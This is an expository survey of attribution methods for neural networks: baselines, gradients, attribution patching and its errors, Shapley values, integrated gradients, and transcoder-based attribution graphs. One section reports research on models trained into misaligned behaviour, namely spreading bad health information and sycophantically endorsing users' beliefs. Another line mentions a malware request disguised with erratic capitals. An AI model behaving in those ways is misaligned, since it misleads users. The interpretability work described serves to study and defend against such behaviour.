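A raw logit has no foil, and this can make it misleading, since a component can raise every logit equally without changing any probability. Using the logarithm of the probability avoids this, because it makes the whole vocabulary the contrast class. When the logits change slightly, the log probability of "Mary" changes by

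(change in the logit of "Mary") − (average change over all tokens, weighted by probability)

In the Mary-and-John task, "John" gets very little of the probability that doesn't go to "Mary", so attributing the log probability of "Mary" mainly explains why the model chose "Mary" over continuations other than "John".

In the early 2020s, researchers began building foils into explanations of language models' predictions. They applied gradients and deletion tests to the difference between the predicted word's score and that of a chosen alternative, the foil. The same prediction could therefore have different explanations for different foils.

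Attribution methods contrast the cause with a baseline. When people blame something, they imagine what would have happened without it, but it isn't obvious what an image "without" a certain pixel would be. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* therefore defines attribution relative to a baseline input, such as a black image. Even methods that don't mention a baseline have one. Multiplying each coefficient of a linear model by the value of its input compares that value with zero. A gradient compares the input with a slightly altered copy of itself.

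The post presents a method called integrated gradients. For an input x and a baseline x′, the credit for input number i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient for input i on the straight line from x′ to x)

The credits add up to the difference between the model's output on x and its output on x′. The post recommends a baseline that gives an output near zero so that people can treat the scores as a property of the input alone, but the scores still depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit even if the network recognizes an object by its blackness. Ablation and patching likewise need an alternative value to compare with a component's activation.

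### One house, two rankings

The baseline can reverse a ranking even in a very simple model. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house, in thousands of dollars, as

price = 2 × floor area in square meters + 20 × number of bathrooms

For a house with 100 square meters and 3 bathrooms, the model predicts 260. Each input's credit is its coefficient times its difference from the baseline.

| Baseline | Predicted price of baseline | Credit to floor area | Credit to bathrooms |
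|---|---|---|---|
| Zero area, zero bathrooms | 0 | 200 | 60 |
| Average house (95 m², 1 bathroom) | 210 | 10 | 40 |
| Neighbor's house (105 m², 3 bathrooms) | 270 | −10 | 0 |
| Mean of the credits for the last two | 240 | 0 | 20 |

Floor area adds more to the price than bathrooms do when we compare the house with one that has neither, and bathrooms add more when we compare it with an average house. Both rankings are correct, but someone asking why this house costs more than most would want the second, since no buyer is choosing between it and a house with no floor area. Compared with the neighbor's larger house, this house's floor area lowers its price, just as moderate smoking lowers the risk of cancer compared with heavy smoking.

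The last row shows what can happen when a method averages over several baselines, as some popular methods do. Floor area makes a difference in both comparisons, but the differences cancel out, so it gets zero. This is one of Northcott's mixed cases, which averaging reduces to a single number.

### How much disagreement comes from baselines?

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested whether such choices explain why popular methods often disagree about which inputs matter most. They divided the methods into four groups: plain gradients, methods with a fixed baseline (usually zero), methods that let the user choose a baseline, and methods that average over many baselines drawn from the data. They generated artificial tables of data in which the outcome was a sum of separate effects, so they knew how much each variable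 contributed. In their main comparisons, they used 12 variables, trained networks on the data 200 times, and measured how closely each method's scores rose and fell with the true contributions.

When Koenen and Wright put the variables on standard scales centered on zero, most methods largely agreed, except plain gradients and one fixed-baseline method. Methods with a zero baseline did worse when the effects were nonlinear, especially if zero was no longer a typical value. Using each variable's average as the baseline corrected much of this in the methods that allowed it. They concluded that different baselines cause most of the disagreement.

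The study's measure of agreement, correlation, somewhat favors that conclusion. Correlation ignores any constant added to all of a variable's scores, and changing the baseline in a linear model only adds such constants. The study therefore shows that many methods track the same effects apart from the baseline, but they can still rank the variables differently for a single prediction, as they do for the house. Plain gradients did badly at measuring contributions to individual predictions. But in another test, where only half of 20 variables had any effect, they separated the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly when the effects were linear.

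Later work, such as Asiaee's, applies the point about baselines to the replacement values used inside language models. But Koenen and Wright used small networks and data without interactions between variables, so their estimate of how much disagreement baselines cause may not hold for a transformer, whose components constantly affect one another.

In the three-component network described earlier, splitting the sum and setting a to zero gave different scores to a, although both methods compare a's actual value with zero and measure the same output. The scores differed because only the second method let b respond to the change in a. So two methods can share both contrasts and still disagree if they make different assumptions about what else may change.

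## What question does a gradient answer?

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny intervention, per unit of change. Take an activation a and an output measure M, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". If a is a single number, its gradient is the value that

(M after do(a := a + ε) − M) / ε

approaches as ε shrinks to zero. If a is a vector, such as a head's output, the gradient ∇M has one such number for each entry. As with any intervention, only what lies downstream of a responds, so the gradient covers every route from a to the output, including routes through later heads and MLPs. A single backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients for training, yields the gradients for all inputs and activations at once.

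A gradient measures how the output would respond to a very small change from the actual case. This is a kind of dependence, but only between nearly identical cases, whereas the but-for test removes the cause altogether. The gradient resembles Lewis's idea of influence, restricted to the smallest possible alterations, so it would give credit to the gust of wind and none to Suzy's throw when the Smart Rock is in the air.

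Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive the gradient as the limit of a causal effect, as above, but object that it can hide an input's importance because it depends on the values of the other inputs. In a model that computes y = a × b, the gradient for a is b, so a gets a score of zero whenever b is zero. They prefer to average over the other inputs' values, which helps someone who wants to know how much a matters in general. But if the question is about one prompt on which b is zero, the gradient is right, because changing a alone would not have changed the output.

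Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants. The network's computations determine what it would output if we changed the number in the income field and left the other fields unchanged, so we can answer that causal question without assumptions about how the data arose. But the gradient for income doesn't tell us what would happen if an applicant got a raise, since a raise might also change the applicant's savings and debts. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), gradients aren't causal at all without assumptions about how the data arose, but this is true only of questions like the one about the raise.

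### When the gradient is zero

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model's only input is x, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When x is 2, the output is 1. It would have been 0 if x had been 0, so x is responsible for the difference. But the gradient is zero, because a slightly smaller x would still give an output of 1. This is called saturation, and it happens when a cause has pushed the output onto a flat part of the curve.

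Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a failure. Under their Sensitivity axiom, if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate the axiom because they don't use a distant baseline. Zero is the correct answer if we ask whether a slightly smaller x would have lowered the output, but people usually want to know whether x made a difference compared with 0, and for that question zero is wrong. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly objects that researchers present such scores as showing which features are responsible for an output when the scores estimate local sensitivity.

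Attention heads saturate easily. A head compares a vector from the current position (the query) with one from each earlier position (the key), and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that set how much the head draws from each position. Suppose a head puts 99.9% of its weight on "Mary". The slope there is only 0.1 percentage points of weight per unit of score. Going by that slope, lowering the score for "Mary" by 7 would reduce its weight by 0.7 points, but the weight would actually fall to about 48%.

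The output measure can be saturated too. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 99.9%, the gradient of that probability is close to zero for almost every component, even though the logit difference can still change.

### Estimating a patch from a slope

A gradient also ignores how active a component is. In the three-component network described earlier, b has a gradient of 1 although its value is 0 and it adds nothing to y. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two activations takes this into account:

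estimated effect = ∇M · (a′ − a)

Here a is the activation on the prompt we are studying, where we also compute the gradient, and a′ is the replacement. If a′ comes from a second prompt, this is attribution patching, which estimates the result of activation patching. If a′ is zero or an average, the formula estimates the result of an ablation. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input, the version for inputs, as a first-order approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero.

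Nanda introduced the method to language models in *Attribution Patching* to reduce computation. It uses two forward passes and one backward pass to produce estimates for every component. Nanda estimated a speedup of about 30,000 times when covering every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The saving matters even more for neurons because there are so many of them. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

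The estimate is exact if the output changes at a constant rate between a and a′. In the three-component network, changing a from 2 to its second-prompt value of 1.6 lowers y by 0.4, and the formula gives 0.4. Changing a to 0 lowers y by only 0.5, but the formula gives 2, because b responds only once a falls below 1.5 and the gradient at a = 2 doesn't reflect that response. The estimates for setting each of the three components to zero are 2, 0 and 1. These are the components' own terms in the sum, so someone who took them for ablation results would be looking at contributions.

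In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for head outputs but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP, where patching makes a much larger change. He recommended the method for finding candidates to check by other means. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored connections between components and reported that the estimates were weakly related to exact patching results (R² = 0.27) and about twice as large as the true effects. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues found far closer agreement for heads in Llama-3.1-70B, so agreement in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another.

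Some errors make important components look unimportant. Kramár and colleagues traced many of these to queries and keys in saturated attention, and fixed them by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps. Other errors came from cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the estimate of the reduction is 10% too high, at 9.9, the estimated total effect is 0.1 instead of 1.

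### How large is the error?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the error from a Taylor expansion. Write δ for a′ − a, and imagine moving from a to a′ in a straight line as t goes from 0 to 1. The exact effect of the patch equals the average slope along the line. Attribution patching uses the slope at the start. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the average differs from the starting slope by half that rate. The rate is δᵀHδ, where H (the Hessian) is a matrix that records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each entry of a changes. So:

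exact effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The remainder arises because the curvature can change along the line. Suppose H changes by at most L per unit of distance. By point t, the curvature along the line has changed by at most L t‖δ‖³, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, and a change there affects only the remaining 1 − t of the line. Integrating t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 gives 1/6, so the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6. If δ doubles, the half-term becomes four times as large and this bound eight times as large.

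Zhang and Wang's correction adds the half-term to the estimate. A second backward pass supplies it without anyone having to write out H, and the whole calculation takes a little under three times as long as attribution patching. They also use the half-term to define a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

If R is 0.1, the main missing term is a tenth of the estimate, and if R is 1, it is as large as the estimate and could cancel it. In GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated names ranks 7th on the Mary-and-John task under exact patching but 27th under attribution patching, so checking only the top 20 estimates would miss it. The head's R is 1.32, and the correction moves it up to 12th.

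Whether a gradient-based estimate can be trusted depends mostly on how later layers respond, so the error is hard to predict from the component alone. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the whole path to the output in three models. The whole path's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimate gave errors above 750%.

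They tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The table shows some of their results for the five heads with the largest exact effects. Errors are percentages of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
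| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, completing facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia-410M, δ is so large that the one-step correction overshoots and increases the error. The five-step version fixes this by recomputing the slope and curvature at five points along the line. Neither version helps much with factual prompts. The one-step correction works better for typical heads. Their median error was only about 4% to 7% before correction, and the correction reduced it by 72% to 90%. For neurons measured before their activation function, the median error was about a third, and the correction reduced it by 56% to 67%.

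The reliability score catches most large errors but also raises many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. The score can also miss an error completely. In the three-component network, y is a straight line near a = 2, so R is zero even though the estimate for removing a is wrong by 1.5. Zhang and Wang's bound assumes a smooth function, which rules out this sharp corner, but a smooth function can also be nearly straight at first and bend later. Recomputing the slope at five points would reduce the estimated drop from 2 to 0.8, closer to the true drop of 0.5.

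Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and learn corrections from the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tested this in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that a component's error tended to recur across prompts for the same task. Corrections learned on some factual prompts reduced the error in components' average effects on other factual prompts by 75% to 79%. On a single prompt, where there was less to learn from, corrections reduced the error by at most 26%.

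### Debugging misaligned completions

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used gradients to look for learned features behind bad behavior. Their first model had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in other ways. They sampled 35 pairs of completions from this model, each pair containing one misaligned and one aligned completion of the same prompt. A second study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

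For each feature and each token of the prompt, they computed

−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the completion's loss (the negative logarithm of its probability). This estimates how much less likely the completion would become if the feature went back to its average level. Exact ablation was too expensive because their autoencoders typically have two million features. They then subtracted the score for the good completion from the score for the bad one. Both completions follow the same prompt, so a is the same for both and only g differs. The baseline for the cause is the feature's average level, and the foil for the effect is the good completion.

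They took the 100 features with the largest differences and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations or suppressing it while the model writes. GPT-5 graded the results. Suppressing many of these features made the misaligned models behave better, and adding them made a separate, aligned model behave worse. Features chosen for being more active in the misaligned model than in the aligned one had these effects less often, and the effects were smaller on average.

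The same feature ranked first in both studies. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. It was most active on emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary text, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. Checking both the activating text and the effect of steering was sensible, since the text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to what the feature does. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered with features that seemed to represent an AI's disclaimers about itself, and got a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

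Dupre la Tour and Mossing say that a gradient picks out features that could cause a completion, while their score picks out features that did, because those features were also active on the prompt. Steering mostly tests whether a feature could cause a completion. It shows that the provocative feature can produce misaligned text, which is good evidence that the method finds features useful for controlling the model's behavior. It doesn't show how much the feature contributed to the original 35 misaligned completions. An exact ablation of the top features on those prompts would have tested that more directly, and it would have been feasible for 100 features.

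### When the slope is what you want

An investigator who plans to steer a model gently may want to know the first-order effect itself. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) set out to measure this effect in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They specify an intervention, multiply the change it makes by the gradient, and average over prompts. Across four combinations of model and autoencoder, the result closely matched the effect of small steering steps. For ablations of single features, which are larger changes, it correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases where the ablation had an effect. Predictions based on how the feature's activity varied with the output across prompts were correct in only 17% to 35%.

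One of their examples is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method based on such associations ranked one feature first, but setting it to zero barely changed the probability. Setting its 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised the probability to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results closely.

### Learning the scores

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to train attribution scores. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components as they are, and moves the rest toward their values on a second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the kept components better preserve the original answer. The first adjustment amounts to gradient times difference, computed in the partly patched network. After many steps, the scores instead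 indicate which components, kept together, would preserve the behavior if the others were replaced.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard test of how well methods find the components behind a behavior, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the next-best method scored 1.95. These scores are hard to interpret because they measure how strongly the selected components favor the right answer over the wrong one, relative to the full network, which scores 1. An average of 5.6 means that the selected components usually favor the right answer far more strongly than the full network does, perhaps because the method leaves out components that oppose that answer. Arora and colleagues note that the measure has no upper limit, and they add another that counts how often a small set of components still favors the right answer. On that second measure, their method beat integrated gradients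 for some kinds of component and scored slightly lower for others.

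## What question does splitting an output into contributions answer?

There are two ways to split an output into contributions. One is to record what each component added to the output in the actual run. The other is to choose a baseline and divide up the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. The two are easy to confuse because both give scores that add up to a total, but a component that added nothing in the actual run can still get a large share of the difference.

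### What each component wrote

Direct logit attribution is the simplest kind of record. It credits each component with its own term in the sum that makes up the logit difference. For a head with output o, that term is

(u(Mary) − u(John)) · o / s

where u(Mary) and u(John) are the two names' unembedding vectors and s is the factor by which the network rescales the final stream on this prompt.

The score is also a causal effect. It equals how much the logit difference would fall if we deleted the head's output from the final sum and kept everything else, including s, fixed. This is a direct effect because later components don't respond to the deletion, so the name movers score highly whether or not other heads could have replaced them. But a head that only helps the name movers find the right name has a low or zero score, because the unembedding doesn't map its output to a name.

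Layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique from 2015, traces credit further back. It starts with the output's score and passes it down one layer at a time, in proportion to what each lower component supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of component j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that component i, one layer down, adds to j's input. If j has a relevance of 6 and gets 2 units of input from one component and 1 from another, those components receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

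This rule divides a sum, and some steps in a transformer aren't sums. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) turns them into sums by holding parts of the computation at their actual values. It fixes the rescaling factors and the attention weights, so each head's output becomes a plain weighted sum. Common activation functions multiply their input x by a factor that depends on x, and *RelP* fixes that factor too. This amounts to using the slope of the straight line from zero to the neuron's actual value, whereas a gradient uses the slope of the curve at that value. Where a layer multiplies two numbers, crediting each with the whole product would count it twice, so *RelP* credits each with half.

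RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with these coefficients. Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts with the names swapped. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's high correlation is surprising because exact patching lets the attention weights respond, and RelP ignores that response. At least on this task, misleading local slopes seem to have caused more error than leaving out the routes through the attention weights.

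In this form, RelP estimates what patching measures, because it multiplies each coefficient by the difference in activation between two prompts. With a baseline of zero, it multiplies the coefficient by the activation itself, so it again splits the output into contributions.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used RelP to find about 200 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". When the researchers set every other MLP neuron to its average value, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb form. When they ablated only those 200, it lost nearly all of that preference.

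Tracing credit back through several layers is difficult because an early neuron may act entirely through a later one. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds no clearly unbiased way to handle this. A method that doesn't trace credit through later MLPs gives too little credit to neurons that act through them, while a method that does can credit the early and later neurons for the same effect. The two methods shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024, so the choice matters mostly for weaker contributors.

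### Dividing a difference

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy for saturation, takes the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at a baseline, and divides it among the inputs. The method moves all the inputs together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. Each small step changes the output by the sum of each input's gradient times the distance it moved. An input's credit is the total of its own terms over all the steps, so the credits add up to the full difference, a property called completeness. In the earlier example of saturation, the gradient is zero at x = 2, but the average slope from 0 to 2 is 0.5, so x gets a credit of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

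Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players earns together. Let v(S) be the output when the members of a set S are present and everything else is at its baseline. With n players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The formula looks worse than it is. Add the players one at a time, note how much the output changes when i joins, and average over all possible orders. In any single order the changes add up to the full difference, so Shapley values are complete too.

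Two complete methods can still disagree. Suppose a kitchen has enough flour for three cakes but enough eggs for only one, so it can make one cake. Starting from a baseline of an empty kitchen, integrated gradients increases both supplies in proportion. Eggs limit the number of cakes at every point along the way, so they get all the credit. Shapley values average over both orders of adding the ingredients, and each ingredient gets half the credit because whichever is added second makes the cake possible.

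We can apply both methods to the three-component network from earlier, in which y = a + b + c and b rises to 1.5 if a goes to zero. For the Shapley values, we set components outside the set S to zero and let those inside it compute their values as usual.

| Component | Own term in the sum | Shapley value | Integrated gradients, one component at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
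| c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

Component b outputs zero on this prompt, yet it gets a quarter of the total Shapley credit. This is because b joins before a in half of the orders, and b outputs 1.5 when a is still at zero. The share is a reasonable measure of how much the network gains from having b available, but a poor explanation of how the output came to be 3 on this prompt, since b added nothing to it.

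The last column uses Arora and colleagues' definition for neurons, in which a single neuron moves from its baseline to its actual value and later components respond. The integral of a slope is the total change, so the exact score equals the effect of setting that neuron to its baseline. These scores need not add up to any particular total, and here they account for only half of the output. "Integrated gradients" can therefore mean dividing a whole difference among the inputs or estimating an ablation, depending on whether the inputs move together or one at a time.

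### How to build an attribution graph

Direct logit attribution shows which components directly raised the logit for "Mary" but not what made them do it. Tracing those causes back through the MLPs is hard because their neurons respond nonlinearly to mixtures of many signals. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a wider network that predicts the MLP's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this idea into attribution graphs, which show how features on one prompt influence other features and finally the output.

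The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

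The replacement model isn't accurate enough to explain a particular output, so the researchers adjust it to fit one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's estimate of it, and add these differences back as constants, which appear in the graph as error nodes. They also freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from that run. The adjusted model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly, however inaccurate the transcoder is.

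With those quantities frozen, features affect one another linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a later feature t is

(activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

where the weight adds up every route through the residual stream and the frozen heads. A feature's input, before its own activation function, is the sum of its incoming edges and some constants. In effect, the researchers repeat direct logit attribution for every active feature instead of only for the output.

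A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, which gives a matrix A. A path's strength is the product of its edges, and adding up paths of every length gives

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They use this to determine each node's influence on the output. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

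For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. One set of features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Another set represents an approximate sum in the low nineties, and the two sets together produce 95.

### Testing the graphs

The researchers tested this account by setting features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The last digit looks like it came from 9 + 9, but suppressing the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 we would expect from the same pattern, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits.

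They also ran broader checks on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The effect sizes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph implied. In another test, they made the same change to the adjusted replacement model and to the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

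Several choices make these checks easier to pass than they sound. The researchers kept the attention weights frozen during the interventions, which nearly guarantees that a direct edge will have the predicted effect, so only the indirect effects could show the graph to be wrong. In the case studies, they usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to set features well below zero because setting them to zero barely changed the output. The checks support the broad paths in the graph more than the exact size of any edge.

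### What the graphs leave out

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting part, why the model attended to that word, because the method freezes the attention weights.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) fills in some of this. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the product of a query and a key, each of which is a sum over features, so the score expands into one term for each pair of features. In the Sally example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what those heads could match, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt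 names. The method explains attention scores but not why one position outweighed the others in the softmax. It also uses features of the residual stream instead of transcoder features, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead. They retrained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to use as few attention connections as possible. The models kept 0.22% and 0.44% of their connections, with only a small loss in prediction quality. With so few connections, researchers can feasibly name the heads behind each edge of a graph, but the graph then explains the retrained model, which may not work the way the original did.

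By default, a graph also leaves out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. When it answers a question about Michael Jordan, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which extends attribution graphs to image generators, splits up each feature's input before the activation function. That works even for a feature that stayed off, so an investigator who already suspects a particular feature can ask what kept it off, but finding the right one among millions is still hard.

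The error nodes hold whatever the transcoder failed to capture, which is sometimes nearly everything. When a request for malware was disguised with erratic capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem in earlier work with sparse autoencoders, where removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the part the researchers had interpreted depended on computation they hadn't explained.

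In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) measured how much error nodes can hide. They edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and built graphs with a transcoder trained on the unedited model. The share of the prompt's influence on the output that ran through features rather than error nodes typically fell by about 0.3. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for explaining each node's inputs, fell by only about 0.06. The contributions still added up exactly because the error nodes made up the difference, so an exact sum is not evidence that the labeled features explain the output.

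### Does a contribution show what produced the output?

Among attribution methods, those that record contributions come closest to answering Hall's question about production. They follow the active steps from a component to the output and ignore inactive backups. Suppose we replaced b in the small network with a component that always outputs zero. The actual run would be the same, and a's own term would still be 2. But a's Shapley value would rise from 1.25 to 2, and the effect of ablating a would rise from 0.5 to 2. If we want to know what a did on this prompt, the answer shouldn't depend on what b would have done without a.

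Like production, attribution graphs also tend to leave out double prevention, where one event helps an outcome by stopping something that would have prevented it. Billy helped the bombing this way by shooting down Enemy, and the features for Michael Jordan help Haiku answer by suppressing something that would have stopped it. The answer depends on that suppression, but no chain of active features leads through the suppression to the answer.

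The size of a contribution depends on what we count as zero, though. We could add 5 to a and subtract 5 from c on every prompt, and adjust b's formula to match. The network would compute the same y, but the components' own terms would change from 2, 0 and 1 to 7, 0 and −4. Patching in values from a second prompt would still give the same results, because the constants cancel. Even "b added nothing" assumes that a component with zero output is inactive. That is natural for a neuron whose activation function outputs zero when it is off, but an attention head's weights must add up to 1, so it always writes something. We can subtract a head's average output to see what it did beyond the usual, but then the score depends on a baseline again.

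This objection seems right about the numbers, but it is weaker against the claim that a component took part in an active chain leading to the output. Hall sorts events into producers and non-producers without measuring how much each one produced, so we shouldn't expect a unique percentage from any method based on his account.

The choice of components is a more serious worry. The network itself computes each head and neuron separately, but researchers train a transcoder's features to imitate the network, and these can produce the right output through a different computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example in which the original network takes the absolute value of each input number separately. When one input recurred often in the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognized that whole input and produced its answer, although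 the network has no such feature.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a two-layer network built to check whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer tests each pair, and the second combines the results. The trained transcoder reproduced every output but never used a second-layer feature. It wrote the final answer directly from first-layer features. Training encourages this because every additional active feature adds to the penalty, whereas letting an active feature write to more layers increases it only slightly.

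The same work found signs of this in Gemma-2-2B. Graphs from a cross-layer transcoder placed nearly all of the contribution to the output in the first two layers, while graphs from single-layer transcoders spread it evenly. This is weaker evidence than the toy network because nobody knows the true route in Gemma. A cross-layer transcoder can also write directly to later layers, which would shift some credit to earlier layers even if its graph were faithful. Still, a graph that leaves out a real intermediate step misdescribes how the network produces the output, even if it predicts that output perfectly. Graphs made from the network's own neurons avoid this risk, though they may be harder to read.

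Later components can also erase what earlier ones wrote. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit difference, and a later MLP reads the head's output and writes −4. Direct logit attribution still gives the head a score of 4, even though the MLP cancelled its contribution. Something similar happens in real models. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often push down the leading token. Methods that trace intermediate steps handle this case better, because adding up every route from the head to the output gives 4 − 4 = 0, but they have to keep the signs. The influence score used to prune attribution graphs ignores signs, so it counts both routes as support. Mazur and colleagues note that in their own graphs, adding up a feature's contributions over all positions in an image can also hide contributions that cancel.

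A forward pass fits Hall's notion of production, which requires an active chain of steps but not a conserved quantity. Someone who follows Salmon and Dowe might object that nothing like momentum passes from one component to the next, since ten heads can read the same vector from the stream without using any of it up. Relevance propagation does keep a total constant, but only because its rules require it, and different rules can keep the same total while dividing it differently. So a relevance of 4 isn't an amount of anything that traveled through the network.

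It is therefore fair to say that these methods trace how an output was produced, provided they follow the intermediate steps and those steps belong to the model. Direct logit attribution by itself shows only which components added to the final sum.

### Predicting what would have happened

People often use contributions to predict what would happen if something changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on this for every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. For flexible enough models, using these methods' scores to predict whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output can be no better than random guessing. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

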